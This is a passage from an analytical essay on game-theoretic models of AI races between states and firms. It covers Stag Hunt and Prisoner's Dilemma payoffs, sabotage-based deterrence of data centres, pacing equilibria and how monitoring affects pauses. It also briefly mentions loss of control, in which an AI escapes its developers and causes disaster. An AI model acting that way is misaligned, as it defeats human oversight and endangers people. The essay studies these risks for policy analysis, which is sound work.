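For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (*P* = 0.5 and *W* = 1), the formulas give these thresholds for *C*.

| *s* when racing | *σ* | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
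| 0.95 | 0.1 | 2.93 | 5.16 |

Doubling *σ* halves *b*, so racing gives less advantage and both thresholds fall. Raising *s* from 0.85 to 0.95 moves the thresholds in opposite directions, because *s* sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained from it.

If the rival pauses, a state that races at a safety level of 0.85 wins 82 percent of the time, and one that races at 0.95 wins 62 percent of the time. Compared with pausing, racing raises the state's chance of a safe win by 19 points at 0.85 and by 9 points at 0.95. The chance that it causes a disaster is 12 percent at 0.85 and 3 percent at 0.95. The benefit of racing is therefore about half as large at the safer level, but the danger is only a quarter as large, so a disaster would have to be worse to deter the state from racing.

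If the rival races, pausing lowers a state's chance of a safe win by 24 percentage points at 0.85 and by 10 points at 0.95. It also lowers the overall chance of disaster by 2.7 points at 0.85 and by 1.9 points at 0.95. The loss shrinks much more than the benefit, so a milder disaster is enough to justify pausing at 0.95.

The two effects move the thresholds in opposite directions. If the risk fell to 5 percent but racing still brought as much speed, the thresholds would rise to 6.8 and 32. If the risk stayed at 15 percent but racing brought only the speed that corresponds to an *s* of 0.95, they would fall to 0.3 and 0.8. A government might well conclude that racing is safer without changing its estimate of how much time safety work takes, and no value of *s* can represent that.

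Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds": Trust, which is the Stag Hunt; Subversion, in which only the laggard races; Safe Harmony, in which both states pause; and Preemption, in which both race. None of the four is Deadlock, because both states always prefer mutual pausing to mutual racing. In this model, mutual racing is worth *s* times as much as mutual pausing, minus the expected loss from a disaster, and neither state benefits from having superintelligence sooner.

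Their formulas also do not support their claim that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are neck and neck. With *s* at 0.85, *σ* at 0.1 and *W* at 1, mutual racing is the only equilibrium between equals if *C* is below 1.6. If the leader has a 79 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, mutual racing is the only equilibrium for any *C* below 3.1. The laggard then has more to gain from cutting corners, and the leader still has reason to cut corners in response. This range of *C* shrinks again only when the lead is larger.

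### Whether a restrained country is still building

In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the states always wins, even if both pause. They describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but every outcome includes it. A mutual "pause" in the model is a slow contest to build a perfectly safe system, and equally matched states have an even chance of winning it.

A moratorium usually means that nobody builds the system. Suppose, then, that a state that pauses cannot win. If its rival races, the chance of disaster is 15 percent whatever the state does, but racing gives it some chance of coming first. Racing would therefore be the best reply to racing however large *C* was, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues, though for a different reason. Between equals, Safe Harmony exists only because a pausing state has an 18 percent chance of winning with a safe system against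 a racing rival. So a good part of the difference between these models comes from assumptions about what a restrained state does while its rival races, and much less comes from assumptions about how dangerous AI is.

Allowing only two safety levels also matters. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments do decide in such coarse steps, but they suggest adding a third option of continuing development with more attention to safety. They expect this option to be the rational choice only in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone".

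Their formulas can be used to test this by letting each state also race carefully, at a safety level of 0.95. Suppose *C* is 2.5 and the states are evenly matched, with *σ* at 0.1 and *W* at 1. With only the original two options, a mutual pause is stable because it is worth 0.50 to each state, while racing alone is worth 0.39. But racing carefully against a pausing rival is worth 0.51, so the pause breaks down. If both then race carefully, neither has reason to change, and each gets 0.35 instead of the 0.50 it would have had without the moderate option. For a mutual pause to survive even the smallest amount of corner-cutting, *C* must be at least 4, compared with 1.59 when the only alternative is an outright race. An agreement that deterred flagrant racing might therefore do little to deter a rival from racing with most of its precautions in place.

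### How much better first place is than second

The gain from racing is proportional to *A* − *B* in one model and to *W* in the other. If *W* is 0.7, the thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86 fall to 0.81 and 5.9. If *W* is below 0.39, a state should pause if its rival does, even if a disaster would be no worse for that state than losing a winner-takes-all race.

Those who favour racing think winning is worth a great deal because they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence could gain a strategic monopoly. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains how a small lead could grow that large. Once AI automates AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, and the leader can use its growing advantage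 to interfere with rivals' projects while building an economic and then a military lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a widely read 2024 forecast quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, warns that a country that is months behind could be left behind permanently.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the prize is smaller. They think the advantage is more likely to depend on the size of the gap in capability than on reaching some threshold first. A state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If the advantage came from reaching a threshold, a one-week lead would be enough.

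They then give reasons why a wide lead would be hard to keep. Pushing the frontier forward may be more costly than catching up, partly because a laggard can train its own systems on the outputs of a rival's. It can also steal the leader's model. On a five-point security scale, where 5 means able to withstand the best-resourced states, they place AI companies at 2 or 3. A desperate laggard might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could widen the lead faster than a laggard could close it by these means. But at that speed the leader would be more likely to lose control of its own systems, which would make the advantage useless to a state.

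Two further obstacles come from outside the AI industry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects the technology to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and its use. Delaney argues that an attempt to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal would probably leave some warheads working, potentially dozens, and that these may be enough to deter even a country with superintelligence.

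These arguments make a permanent lead less certain, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Several depend on conditions that could change. For example, developers could improve their security, perhaps with help from AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their case is inconclusive and lower the benefit of racing only "modestly". In their matrix, however, this reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which equals the payoff for mutual restraint and is the point at which racing stops being dominant. If they had reduced it to 3.1, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

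Some strategists reject the idea of a single finishing line. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win or slow the race, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course development takes. In a payoff matrix, this would raise the payoff for coming second, making racing less tempting and restraint less dangerous.

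### Adding sabotage to the options

Real governments can also try to stop a rival from building AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. An agreement that limited only the pace of development would not remove the incentive for sabotage in Root's first game.

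Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage can deter states from trying to dominate through AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, a state that tries to dominate should expect its rivals to disable its AI project, by covertly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by physically attacking its data centres.

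If *c* is 10 in the RAND matrix, racing alone is worth 66, mutual restraint 60 and holding back alone 34. Suppose sabotage would leave a racer with 40. The racer will then prefer restraint if it puts the chance of sabotage above 23 percent, so the threat can work even if sabotage is far from certain.

The rival must also want to carry out the threat. If it does nothing, it gets 34. If it attacks and restores the balance, it gets 60 minus its expected loss from retaliation, so attacking is worthwhile only if that loss is below 26 points. Doing nothing would lose it 16 points through a worse chance at the prize and 10 through the danger it would share. A larger prize therefore makes racing more tempting and the threat of sabotage more believable. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination as the first of the proposal's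 key points. Anyone persuaded that the prize is smaller should expect less racing, but should also have less confidence that the threat of sabotage would prevent it.

Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it. Mazarr proposes that each side promise not to attack the other's AI projects and invest in resilience.

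Delaney collects answers to some of these objections. Computing power is concentrated in a fairly small number of places, which makes it easier to attack than Mazarr suggests. A state could begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage to make its limits clear before anyone fires a missile. Vague limits can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty still discourages incursions.

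A different objection concerns the comparison with nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, whereas sabotage has to come before the harm. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics at RAND also published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. They may be right about who would be to blame, but that doesn't make the threat credible.

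Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will mount attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15, so the result shows little more than that sabotage could matter. The calculation also omits the case where deterrence works best, in which the United States never races because it expects to be attacked, leaving China nothing to attack.

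Even a successful threat might not work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the need for large, visible data centres. Deterrence could allow time for safety work or negotiation, but at some risk of war. They leave open whether that risk would be greater than the risk of war from racing.

### Building a weapon and using it

A matrix with the options "race" and "hold back" can also combine decisions that governments make separately. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose it costs 1 to build them, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which building alone is worth 1, neither building is worth 0, both building is worth −1, and being the only one without them is worth −2.

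Once both countries are armed, they face a different decision. If neither strikes, each gets 0. If only one launches a first strike, its rival gets −5 but retaliates with whatever survives, so the attacker gets −2. If both launch first strikes, each gets −4. This is a Stag Hunt with a required trust of only one third. Two countries that can't keep themselves from building the weapons can therefore still avoid using them.

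The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argues on social media that AI allows no such second stage. Ash writes that, in the view of those who fear AGI, making it and "firing" it are the same action. A country that had held back could not retaliate, because by the time it learned of its rival's system, it would be too late to build its own.

Ash's point is strong when the danger is loss of control, since an AI that escapes its developers could cause a disaster without any government deciding to use it. It is weaker when the danger is domination by a rival, because a government with a decisive advantage would still have to choose to overthrow its rival. Delaney notes that this might bring the government more harm than benefit, particularly if some of the rival's nuclear weapons survived. The payoff for losing the race therefore depends partly on a forecast of what the winner would decide. A believable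 promise of moderation would raise that payoff and make racing less attractive. But once a country had such an advantage, outside pressure could no longer make it keep the promise. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, though he doubts that it would agree to such a firm constraint.

### When the order of the payoffs is not enough

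When so many numbers are uncertain, a modeller can claim to need only their order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, advise readers not to put much weight on the figures in their tables beyond the ranking. Relying on the ranking alone is sound if one option is dominant, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Harmony game.

In a Stag Hunt, however, the required trust also depends on how far apart the payoffs are. Let *g* be what a player gains by holding back rather than racing when the rival holds back, and let *l* be what it loses by holding back when the rival races. The required trust is *l*/(*g* + *l*). Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 1. Then *g* and *l* are both 1, and the required trust is 50 percent. If the worst payoff falls from 1 to −3, the ranking stays the same, but *l* rises to 5 and the required trust to 83 percent.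 A government that thought its rival 70 percent likely to hold back should hold back in the first case and race in the second.

This matters for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers and, as described above, lower racing alone to 3. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Any increase in the payoff for mutual restraint would have done the same, but how much each side must trust the other to hold back depends heavily on the size of the increase.

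| Mutual restraint | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 91% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Their conclusion that racing is in no one's interest is plausible if the required trust is 33 percent. If it is 91 percent, the conclusion would hold only between countries that already trusted each other a great deal. The ranking does not distinguish between these cases.

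They have another argument, less reliant on trust, that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 30 percent chance of holding back if the country holds back, and a 20 percent chance if it races. With the payoffs in the last row, holding back is then worth 1.5 and racing 1.4, even though 30 percent is below the required level of trust. But this argument doesn't fit the matrix, which assumes that each side chooses without seeing what the other has done.

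The ranking also doesn't show how fear of defeat affects the decision to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly observes that, in its model, how bad losing is doesn't affect where the Prisoner's Dilemma gives way to the Stag Hunt. That boundary depends on the best reply to a restrained rival, and nobody loses to a rival that isn't building. But how bad losing is does affect the required trust. If the chance of doom is 15 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the required trust is 63 percent when losing is as bad as winning is good, 77 percent when losing is three times as bad, and 89 percent when losing is as bad as doom. All three cases are Stag Hunts with the same ranking, so a government that dreaded defeat could agree that the game is a Stag Hunt and still decide to race.

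## Races that run through many steps

In each matrix so far, the players choose once, without seeing each other's choice. Real developers choose again with every system they train. They earn money from each system, watch what their rivals release, and can then speed up, slow down, stop or restart. A laggard can catch up, partly by copying the leader. Meanwhile, researchers learn more about how dangerous the technology is and what to do about it.

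Repetition alone can change the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If two players expect to keep playing, each can hold back and threaten to race if the other races first. The threat fails if both know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A race to AGI fits neither case neatly, because it ends when AGI arrives but nobody knows when that will be.

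### Returns before the finish

In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues allow the race to run for many rounds. In each round, both countries choose whether to race. With probability 1 − *p*, AGI arrives and they receive the payoffs of the one-shot game. Otherwise, with probability *p*, they collect an interim return on their progress so far and play again. Each country's interim return is *C* if both hold back and *D* if both race. If only one races, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*.

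Suppose that each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives, so neither can punish the other. Mutual restraint is then stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

The bracket containing *c* is what a country gains in the one-shot game by racing against a restrained rival. With the earlier values (*A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.3) and a shared cost *c* of 10, it equals 6, and the one-shot game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the many-step game, countries can still choose restraint if it yields enough more than racing on the way to AGI. If *p* is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average, and restraint must yield 0.67 points more per round than racing. If *p* is 0.5, AGI takes two rounds on average, and restraint must yield 6 points more per round. The outcome can therefore depend on how long countries expect AGI to take, which the one-shot model did not need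 to include.

Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the conditions that make restraint easier. This is true when the one-shot game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not when it is a Stag Hunt. If *c* is 20, racing against a restrained rival loses 4 points in the one-shot game. In the repeated game, restraint then survives only if racing alone earns less than 4 extra points per round when AGI is two rounds away, and less than 0.44 when it is ten rounds away. The farther off AGI is, the less its prize and dangers affect the choice and the more ordinary returns do, so restraint can fail in a Stag Hunt simply because racing earns more in the rounds before AGI.

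Now let the countries respond to each other. Both hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race for good. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose racing earns *k* more per round than mutual restraint, whether or not the rival races too. The condition that Abraham and colleagues derive for this arrangement becomes

*k* < ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*c* − (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)).

The table compares the two versions with *c* back at 10.

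| Average rounds until AGI | *p* | Without punishment, restraint must earn more by at least | With punishment, racing can earn more by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

A country that breaks the arrangement improves its chance at the prize only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it faces the extra danger no matter when AGI arrives. If racing and restraint bring the same benefits before AGI arrives, the threat of the rival racing in response is enough alone to sustain restraint once AGI is more than 1.6 rounds away on average. With the same numbers, racing was the dominant strategy in the one-shot game. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to do the same, so the result depends on how well each country can monitor the other.

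Oddly, racing in the model affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, since *p* stays the same whatever the countries do. Suppose a lone racer lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.8, and countries earn 2 points per round at either pace. The racer then gives up five rounds of interim returns, so racing alone is worth 74, less than the 78 from mutual restraint. With *p* fixed at 0.9, racing alone would be worth 84. Neither figure for racing alone is very convincing, because the model does not discount the future, so getting the prize sooner brings no benefit to offset the lost returns. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later versions let *p* change as knowledge accumulates.

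### Near and distant finish lines

In an older model, the distance to the finish affects which conduct regulators should worry about. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whatever strategy has earned more, instead of working out what their rivals will do. A careful developer needs *W* rounds to finish. An unsafe one is *s* times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but a disaster may wipe out its winnings, and in any round it may be caught and lose its earnings.

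When the finish is near, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the group does better with safe development once the chance of disaster exceeds 33 percent (1 − 1/*s*). But developers who copy one another end up choosing safety only when that chance exceeds 78 percent (1 − 1/(3*s*)). Between these two thresholds, Han and colleagues recommend restraining unsafe development.

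When the finish is distant, payoffs depend mostly on the earnings in each round. With Han and colleagues' costs and revenues, a 50 percent chance in each round that unsafe conduct is exposed, and a 20 percent chance of disaster, each of two developers earns about 1.2 per round if both are unsafe and 1.0 if both are safe. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 1.8, because it takes the whole market whenever the rival is exposed. Safety is the dominant strategy, although both developers would earn more if both cut corners. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the roles of racing and restraint reversed, and Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking in this case.

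However, the two recommendations apply at different levels of danger. With these numbers, unsafe work is better for the group in a distant race only if the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, while the case for restraint in a near race applies only above that level. The argument for promoting risk is also based only on the developers' own earnings, and it assumes that a developer can't lose more in a disaster than it has won. That may be reasonable for a faulty commercial product, but not for an accident that harms people outside the race.

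### Watching a rival and responding

Every round of the RAND model is the same, so nobody pulls ahead and AGI gets no closer. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the firms' positions change. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can see the other's exact capability.

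A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Their choices depend on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing each other forever from the threshold worth as much to them as it is under the actual risk.

| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
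|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | only racing |
| between the two cutoffs | both racing and pacing |
| above (1 − *g*)α | only pacing |

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, not on how they got there.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow from racing to pacing. Each loses (1 − *g*)α from its own slower progress but regains (1 − *g*)β because its rival also slows. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer mutual racing, and the game is a Deadlock. The upper cutoff is the growth in profits that a leader gives up when it slows alone. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader would rather pace for a while than race, even against a rival that will never slow down. Slowing alone can help because the danger depends on the more capable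 firm, so a leader on the threshold can keep both firms safe until the follower catches up.

This removes the inescapable Prisoner's Dilemma. Wherever both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing, mutual pacing is an equilibrium, even without a treaty or outside enforcement. Abraham and colleagues also found that, in all their games, a player who expects its rival to race should always race too. Above the upper cutoff, this no longer holds.

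But the model often permits both outcomes and gives no reason to expect one over the other. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. The leader is at the threshold and earns 35 percent more than its rival. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its current rate of profit. If the leader instead paces until the follower catches up, it gets 0.340 if the follower then keeps racing and, by the model's formulas, 0.370 if the follower then paces too. The leader should therefore pace if it thinks the chance that the follower will do the same after catching up is above about 17 percent, assuming the leader can race as soon as it sees the follower do so.

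That is a low threshold, but the leader has little evidence to judge by. In both the pacing and racing equilibria, a firm that is behind races at full speed until it draws level, so its behaviour before then does not show which equilibrium the firms are in.

A head start also makes restraint harder. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, tied firms can pace when the hazard is at least 0.5. A leader that earns 35 percent more than its rival will pace only if the hazard is above 0.70, and a leader that earns about two and a half times as much will pace only if it is above 0.90. Fiercer rivalry widens the range in which both outcomes are possible. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, to 0.2 and 0.4 if *g* is 0.8.

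These hazards are very high when expressed as annual probabilities. Suppose both firms' profits would grow at 40 percent a year if both raced and at 20 percent if both paced, and that a leader slowing alone would lose 40 percentage points of growth. Pacing is then possible only if the effective hazard amounts to at least an 18 percent chance of disaster per year, and racing ceases to be an equilibrium only above 33 percent. The cutoffs are so high because these firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society, as one hopes a government does.

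Letting firms remember the past doesn't settle which outcome to expect either. A threat to race forever after any breach can sustain permanent pacing only where both firms already prefer pacing to mutual racing, so the lower cutoff doesn't change. Some histories also support equilibria in which sufficiently patient firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would from pacing. The ability to restart matters too, because the threat to resume racing makes it safe to slow down. The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't restart. Pacing also becomes harder if a rival's progress stays hidden until deployment.

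### Waiting to learn

The standard theory of investment favours waiting because a firm that postpones an irreversible project can still drop it if the news is bad. Tan argues that in a race to deploy AGI, the fear that a rival will move first outweighs this advantage.

In Tan's model, AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and safe AGI is worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, and each player loses *D* in a disaster, whoever caused it. In a winner-takes-all race, the player that deploys first expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. Both players have the same expected loss from disaster, so leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

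Suppose that *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 200. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose. If *D* doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 112.5. Tan concludes that greater danger enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

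This conclusion comes from comparing leading with following, and in both cases somebody deploys. If *V* is 40, which is inside the region, the leader expects −18 and the follower −40. But if neither deploys, neither loses anything, and if they wait until π reaches 0.9, the leader's expected payoff rises from −18 to 6. Waiting is therefore the best reply to a rival that waits, and deploying is the best reply to a rival that deploys, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. If each has an even chance of leading when both try to deploy, each must be at least 38 percent confident that the other will wait before waiting is the better choice. A greater danger does make it easier to hold back, since with *D* at 400 the required confidence falls to 16 percent.

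Tan's defence is that the race is already under way, and that a rival will accelerate by default and cannot be deterred. If that is true, *D* is irrelevant, but the result then depends mostly on this assumption. Although the model runs in continuous time, its thresholds come from a static comparison of payoffs at the moment of deployment, and Tan leaves it to future research to value the option to wait. Tan's discussion of monitoring also fits the Stag Hunt. Tan expects that a leader that could verify its rival was nowhere near deployment would put safety first, at least until the rival came close.

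Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the danger of running a system of a given capability, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger system. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each step but also more months of exposure at each capability level. With Gan's numbers, if safety researchers learned nothing, delay would increase the total danger, and even a rule made for all developers together would not slow them down.

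### Catching up during a pause

A pause that works at the start may not keep working. This cannot happen in the RAND model, where the conditions for restraint are the same in every round. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries, which at first account for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less to absorb as the gap closes.

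Suppose both countries then agree to pause. Their computing power keeps growing, so if the follower secretly resumes work, it can cover the same gap faster. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, the agreement is worthwhile only while the leader would have at least 6.9 months to respond, because a shorter warning requires monitoring that costs more than the agreement is worth. The pause reaches that limit in month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, it would reach the limit in month 32, and if monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so an agreement is possible but not guaranteed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range.

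Whatever the exact figures, if the means of racing keep growing during a pause, the warning time shrinks, and to last, an agreement needs cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on computing power. The dates, however, do depend on the figures. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81 percent is the value the model needs to reproduce them. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

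### More stages, more unknown numbers

The one-shot RAND model has four inputs, and the repeated version has nine. Fudenberg and Koh's model requires two growth rates, a discount rate, the speed of safety work and a curve relating danger to capability. Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes 16 numbers from the same scenario or from assumption before fitting the rest, and Gan says they are not estimates. Small errors in some of these inputs matter. In the RAND model, earning half a point more or less per round from racing can decide the outcome of a race for a prize of 100.

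Adding stages to a model is a poor choice for forecasting, since it requires more measurement and often leaves either outcome possible. The added stages are more useful for testing arguments. They show, without any measurement, that a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma does not prove that restraint must fail, because it leaves out the possibility that rivals can see each other and respond. Similarly, a one-shot Stag Hunt does not prove that assurance is enough if racing brings large gains along the way.

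Most of these models have only two players. Han and colleagues find that adding players widens the range of conditions in which developers cut corners, even though all would do better with safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find less unsafe conduct in the same game when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. In Gan's model, the effect of an extra laboratory depends on whether it is assumed to add to the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If the total stays the same, each laboratory bears a smaller part of the danger it creates, and going from two laboratories to three raises the share of computing power that each devotes to research from 11 to 50 percent. If each laboratory adds a fixed hazard of its own, the laboratories may slow down as their number grows, although the total danger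 still rises in Gan's examples.

The models of Abraham, Fudenberg and Tan and their co-authors also leave out AI that speeds up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. Gan's model includes both this feedback and several laboratories. In it, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. But the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs, and Gan set the benefit of a head start so that the laboratories would race at that speed. If that benefit were half as large, they would take 29 months, with a 49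 percent chance of catastrophe.

The laboratories in Gan's model also fix their research share at the start and never react to one another, so the model leaves out the reactions that made restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's. Combining the two models could matter a great deal, because at full speed the second half of the progress in Gan's scenario takes only about three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. If a laboratory needed longer than that to notice a rival's breach, its threat to respond in kind would deter little during that period.

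## Hidden capability and uncertain intentions

A threat to race if a rival races deters the rival only if the rival's racing will be detected. This problem does not arise in the matrices in the earlier sections, because both players have the same correct table. Each knows how likely the other is to finish first and how the other ranks the outcomes.

Real governments and firms have to guess at a rival's capability and intentions. They may not know how far ahead the rival is, whether it would hold back if it could safely do so, or how it would treat the loser if it won. Evidence about capability may reveal little about intentions, and vice versa. A count of a rival's chips doesn't show whether it wants an agreement, and a government that sincerely wants one may still be months further along than anyone suspects.

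### When knowing more adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race under different assumptions about what the teams know. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. Going from full safety to none adds one point to a team's score, so capability matters more than corner-cutting when *μ* is large.

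For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Enmity, *e* | Range of capability, *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so the danger comes from races between two weak teams. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead and cuts corners whenever the rival is close, even if both are very capable. As *μ* grows, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so openness is more dangerous in most of the table.

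The fourth row is an exception. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues point this out, though in their conclusion they write only that more information increases the risk. Their safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capability, is hard to arrange. They thought it close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew what building such an AI would take.

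In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is near zero, the two states have nearly equal chances of winning, and when it is very large, even a small lead makes a state almost certain to win.

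The next table applies their model to two states that know each other's capabilities, with enmity at 0.9.

| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance that a score lead of 0.1 wins | Risk of disaster if capabilities are equal | Risk if one state's capability is higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 26% | 9% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% | 10% |
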